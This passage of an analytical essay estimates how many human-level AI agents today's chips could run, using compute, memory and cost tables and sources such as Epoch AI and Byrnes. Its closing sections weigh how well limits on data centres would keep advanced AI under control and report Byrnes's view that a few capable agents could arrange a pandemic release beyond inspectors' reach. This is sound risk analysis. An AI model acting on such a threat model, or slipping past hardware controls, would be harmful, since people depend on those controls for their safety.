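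Tadepalli uses a model of Greenblatt's in which software progress depends on both labour and compute:

progress ∝ labour⁰·⁵⁵ × research compute⁰·⁴⁵

Ten times as much labour with the same compute makes progress about 3.5 times (10⁰·⁵⁵) as fast. This makes any forecast in person-years less reliable. A thousand agents working day and night at human speed could put in thirty person-years of effort in about sixty hours, but they would still have to wait for their experiments.

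AI researchers could also turn small steps into something close to a jump. If better algorithms make AI researchers more productive, and those researchers find still better algorithms, progress can accelerate without new chips. Davidson explains that in many models this depends on a ratio:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below. Suppose research inputs grow fourfold a year. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, r is log 6 ÷ log 4, or about 1.3. If it grows 2.1-fold, the rate from Gundlach and colleagues, r is only about 0.5. Whether progress would speed up or slow down once research is automated therefore depends partly on which past rate is right. Data could also limit progress, for instance if AI needed millions of recorded examples of every job. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent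 an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that such shortages would slow the process but not stop it.

If research is automated, a brain-like algorithm would also probably be found by a company that already owns a very large number of chips. Such a company could run many agents to test old papers and odd ideas that no person has time for, on a scale that a start-up can't match. Greenblatt has pointed out that automated researchers could find data improvements simply by trying them. They could search for better learning rules the same way, since the tests are cheap. If the decisive experiment costs $35,000, as Byrnes's figures imply, a company could run a thousand variants of it for $35 million.

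## How many human-level agents could existing chips run?

A company that trained one human-level agent could copy it onto every chip it could get. The number of copies follows from the division in premise 6, with a correction because some chips do other work and none of them reaches its rated speed:

agents = installed FLOP/s × share in use ÷ brain compute

### Counting the chips

Epoch AI counts the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers by that of an H100 (*AI Chip Sales*). According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and perhaps 16 million of them were running. The total sold had tripled during 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million were sold that year.

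Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues to the end of 2026, and chips take three months to install:

- sold during 2026: 13 million × 2.5 ≈ 33 million
- sold in total: 20 million + 33 million = 53 million
- running: 53 million − 11 million from the last quarter = 42 million

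*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that just over sixty sites account for about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a total of about 44 million, close to the first estimate. The close agreement is partly luck, because some of those sites are still under construction, but 40 million is a reasonable round number.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gives the H100 a rating of about 15,800, on a scale that multiplies trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each. At 8 bits, that is 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so the world total is:

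4 × 10⁷ chips × 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s = 8 × 10²² FLOP/s

Google owns the largest fleet of AI chips. It had about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If its share hasn't changed, it now has about 10 million H100-equivalents. The largest site is Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that it is about 14 times the size of a Huawei site with 81,000 H100-equivalents, which would give it roughly 1.1 million.

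A 40% share in use is generous but possible. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compared a theoretical model with 111 test runs and found that chips serving an LLM reach about 65% of their rated speed. If 60% of all chips ran agents at that speed, the share would be 39%.

| Brain compute (FLOP/s) | All AI chips | Google's fleet | Colossus 2 | One H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 3.2 billion | 800 million | 88 million | 80 |
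| 10¹⁵ | 32 million | 8 million | 880,000 | 0.8 |
| 10¹⁷ | 320,000 | 80,000 | 8,800 | 0.008 |

There are roughly 30 million software engineers in the world, so the middle row gives about one agent for each of them. An agent can also run all 168 hours of the week, so at human speed it works about as many hours as four people with full-time jobs.

But premise 6 is about what the discoverer could run, and no discoverer would have all these chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, slightly more than any other AI developer. On the central estimate of brain compute, those chips could run 1.4 million agents. If the start-up Flapping Airplanes spent its entire $180 million renting H100s at $2.50 an hour, it could run about 6,600 agents for a year, a five-thousandth of the world figure.

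### Memory as the limit

Each agent also needs memory to store what it knows. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 27,000 racks of its GB200 chips, with 13.4 terabytes of fast memory each, and 21,000 racks of GB300 chips, with 20.7 terabytes each. Together these racks hold about 800,000 terabytes and made up roughly 40% of the world's AI compute at that date. If other chips have a similar amount of memory for their speed, today's 40 million H100-equivalents have about 4 million terabytes, and 60% of that is 2.4 million terabytes.

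The table uses the earlier estimates of how much a brain stores. It assumes that every agent has its own separate memory.

| Memory per agent | Basis | All AI chips | Google's fleet | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabytes | Byrnes, first bound | 240 million | 60 million | 6.6 million |
| 100 gigabytes | Byrnes, revised bound | 24 million | 6 million | 660,000 |
| 12 terabytes | 10¹⁴ synapses at 1 bit | 200,000 | 50,000 | 5,500 |
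| 600 terabytes | 10¹⁵ synapses at 4.7 bits | 4,000 | 1,000 | 110 |

If an agent needs one bit for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, the chips' memory could hold only 1/160 as many agents as their compute could run at the central estimate of brain compute. Memory bandwidth is just as limiting. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips shipped since 2022 can read 70 million terabytes a second, and its test runs suggest they achieve about 30% of that in practice. An agent that read its 12 terabytes ten times a second would use 120 terabytes a second, so the chips could run about 175,000 agents.

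Today's LLMs avoid most of this problem because many users can share one copy of the weights. The weights of Kimi K2.6, an open model, fill 500 gigabytes, so a GB200 rack has room for 26 separate copies. But a single copy spread across the rack can serve about 870 users at once before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, because a typical user adds only about 0.3 gigabytes of temporary data.

A brain-like learner would lose some of this advantage, since its weights would change as it worked. After a few months, a copy that had studied tax law would have different weights from one that had studied plumbing. Engineers might store only the differences between copies. If 1% of a 12-terabyte memory changed, each agent would need 120 gigabytes of its own, and the world's chips could hold 20 million agents.

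Even for LLMs, growth in FLOP/s is a poor measure of how fast the number of agents that could be run is growing. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold.

### Published counts

*Foom & Doom 1* puts the number of agents in the hundreds of millions, which fits Byrnes's own assumptions. With today's chips, his brain-compute figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s gives 320 million agents, and his first bound on memory gives 240 million. His revised memory bound gives only 24 million, unless the agents share most of what they know.

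Cannell estimates roughly one agent per graphics chip, but the chips have to work in large groups. He thinks that roughly a thousand chips could together hold one brain-sized network and run a thousand instances of it at once. That would mean tens of millions of agents worldwide, close to the middle row of the compute table. However, they would all be instances of the same mind, and someone with only one chip could not run any.

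Karnofsky's 2022 ratio of training to running compute implies that the chips used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies for a year. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, running one agent for a year takes about 3 × 10²² FLOP, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP equals about 3,000 agent-years. To reach 300 million, the training run would have to be about 10³¹ FLOP. Karnofsky had much larger future training runs in mind, so his ratio is little help in estimating how many agents today's chips could run with an algorithm that took little compute to train. Such an algorithm would make his ratio smaller, because the developer would need fewer chips for training and would have fewer left over to run copies.

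### What a factor of ten does to the argument

If the brain uses ten times as much compute as expected, the argument from brain efficiency weakens in two ways. The same chips can run only a tenth as many human-level agents. The brain's lifetime compute also rises tenfold, so it suggests a tenfold smaller possible reduction in training compute.

If the brain performs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a human upbringing takes about 10²⁶ FLOP, as much as a frontier training run. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five times as much as the upbringing. The brain would then provide almost no evidence that training could take much less compute. A better algorithm might still exist, but believing so would require other evidence. The data gap would remain, because the number of words a child hears doesn't depend on how much computing the child's brain does.

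At 10¹³ FLOP/s, the gap in training compute and the possible population are both very large. The probabilities for each case in the table are illustrative, but they are consistent with Carlsmith's judgement that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough.

| Brain compute (FLOP/s) | Probability | Lifetimes in a 10²⁶ FLOP run | Agents worldwide | Added to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10% | 10,000 | 3.2 billion | 320 million |
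| 10¹⁴ | 25% | 1,000 | 320 million | 80 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 35% | 100 | 32 million | 11 million |
| 10¹⁶ | 20% | 10 | 3.2 million | 640,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10% | 1 | 320,000 | 32,000 |

The median population is 32 million, but the mean is about 410 million. Nearly four-fifths of the mean comes from the top row, which has only a 10% chance of being right. As a forecast, the mean would be too high nine times out of ten, but reporting only the median would leave out the 10% chance that the population is a hundred times larger than the median.

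Averaging brain compute before calculating the population gives a third answer. The probability-weighted mean of the first column is about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, because the highest values dominate it. Dividing the world's total chip compute by that figure gives only 2.6 million agents, compared with a mean population of 410 million. Two people could therefore agree on every probability in the table and still publish "expected" populations that differ by a factor of 160, depending on which quantity they averaged.

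The mean also depends heavily on the probability given to the top row. If the top row had a 2% chance and the second row 33%, the mean would fall to about 180 million and the median would not change. This matters because the lowest figures for brain compute partly assume an algorithm that nobody has found, so they have the weakest support.

Memory limits make the top row even less plausible. Dividing 2.4 million terabytes among 3.2 billion separate agents gives each 0.75 gigabytes, less than a tenth of Byrnes's lowest bound. If every agent needs ten gigabytes of its own, the population can't exceed 240 million in any row, and the mean falls to 96 million.

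### From copies to capability

A million copies of an engineer would not be a million times as useful as one. They would tend to make the same mistakes, for a start. When n advisers each make errors of the same typical size, and any two of their errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging their answers is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

independent advisers = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

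With a correlation of 0.1, ten copies are worth about five independent advisers, and a million copies are worth ten. This applies when the copies all judge the same question. If they do different jobs, such as writing different parts of a program, a million of them can still do a great deal of work.

Byrnes would reply that people are 8 billion copies of roughly one brain design, and that a copy who wants to do industrial design "can just figure it out". People make different mistakes partly because they have led different lives. Agents could also learn from different experiences, but then their weights would differ, and they would need separate memories, which would reduce the number of agents the chips could run. A developer would have to choose between many similar agents and fewer, more varied ones.

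Some work also has to happen in order. If a fraction s of a project can't be divided, n agents can speed it up by at most:

1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

If 5% of the work can't be divided among agents, a thousand agents would finish the project 19.6 times as fast as one agent, and a million would finish 20 times as fast. Faster agents would help more than extra copies, but memory bandwidth limits their speed too. A GB200 rack can read at most 576 terabytes a second, so a 12-terabyte network that filled its memory could take at most 48 steps a second, or about 14 at the efficiency Epoch AI measured. Spreading the network over more racks would speed it up until communication delays between racks became the limit.

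Research agents need chips to run their experiments as well as to run themselves. In Greenblatt's model of software progress, a hundred times as many agents with the same compute for experiments would make progress about thirteen times as fast. If the agents and their experiments share a fixed stock of chips, the best split in the model is 55% for the agents and 45% for the experiments.

The new agents would also have to compete for chips that other people are paying to use. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips alone could have produced 500 million tokens a second, using a model like Kimi K2.6 on tasks with very long inputs. That would be enough for 50 million agents at ten tokens a second each. Demand for tokens seems to be growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value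 of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has recently been doubling about once a month. The term "compute overhang" is slightly misleading because these chips are already busy.

Whether human-level agents would win that competition depends on brain compute again. At $2.50 an hour for an H100:

- at 10¹³ FLOP/s, an agent costs 3 cents an hour
- at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it costs about $3
- at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, it costs about $310

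At $3 an hour, an agent that could do an engineer's job would displace most of what the chips do now, though rental prices would rise as buyers competed for the chips. At $310 an hour, it would be worth running only for unusually valuable work, and most of the 320,000 agents in the bottom row might never be used. A population of tens of millions is therefore plausible on the central estimate. But the agents would change the world mainly by doing things that existing LLM agents can't, and less through their numbers, because large populations of AI agents are already possible.

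### What limits on data centres would catch

Governments that want to control advanced AI could start with large data centres, because there are few of them and they are hard to hide. Epoch AI calculates that five companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026) shows 96 of the largest sites, 76 of them operating.

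These controls would work only if a dangerous system needed that much hardware. The table gives the hardware for one human-level agent, assuming that training takes one lifetime of compute and that each chip runs at 40% of its rated speed. The rated speeds are about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the H100, at 16-bit precision, and 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for the RTX 4090. Training with 8-bit numbers would halve both the number of H100s and the cost.

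| Brain compute (FLOP/s) | RTX 4090 gaming cards to run one agent | H100s to train one in a year | Rental cost of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 0.3 | 0.8 | $17,500 |
| 10¹⁵ | 30 | 80 | $1.75 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 3,000 | 8,000 | $175 million |

In the top row, an enthusiast could train an agent at home. Byrnes expects something close to this. He thinks once the method is known, tens of thousands of groups and individuals around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch, so it would be "only marginally helpful" for governments to know what the giant data centres are running. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he noted that Nvidia had apparently sold 130,000 RTX 4090s by early 2023, mostly to people with gaming PCs.

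On the central estimate, most individuals could not carry out a training run, but many universities and start-ups could. A rule that applied only to training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP would not cover it, because it would use about a tenth of that compute. In the bottom row, a developer would need 8,000 H100s, and cloud companies and chip sellers would almost certainly notice a cluster of that size. But it would be less than 1% of the size of Colossus 2, so a rule meant to cover it would have to apply to clusters much smaller than the best-known ones.

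Some people argue that it would be safer to find the algorithm soon, while there are fewer chips to run it on. If the world's AI compute keeps growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, a two-year delay would make the initial population of agents nearly seven times larger. Byrnes gives this argument little weight because he thinks there are already far more than enough chips, and he would rather have the extra years for safety research.

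Limits on data centres could still restrict how many agents anyone runs, even if they couldn't stop people from training one. On the central estimate, a million agents need 1.25 million H100s, more than Colossus 2 has. That is a strong reason to regulate large sites for anyone worried mainly about one company controlling an enormous AI workforce. Byrnes is more worried about what a few agents could do. He thinks that one or a handful of them, each as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, could probably arrange the release of a new pandemic. If he is right about that and about the gaming card, a government could inspect every large data centre and still miss the computers running such agents.
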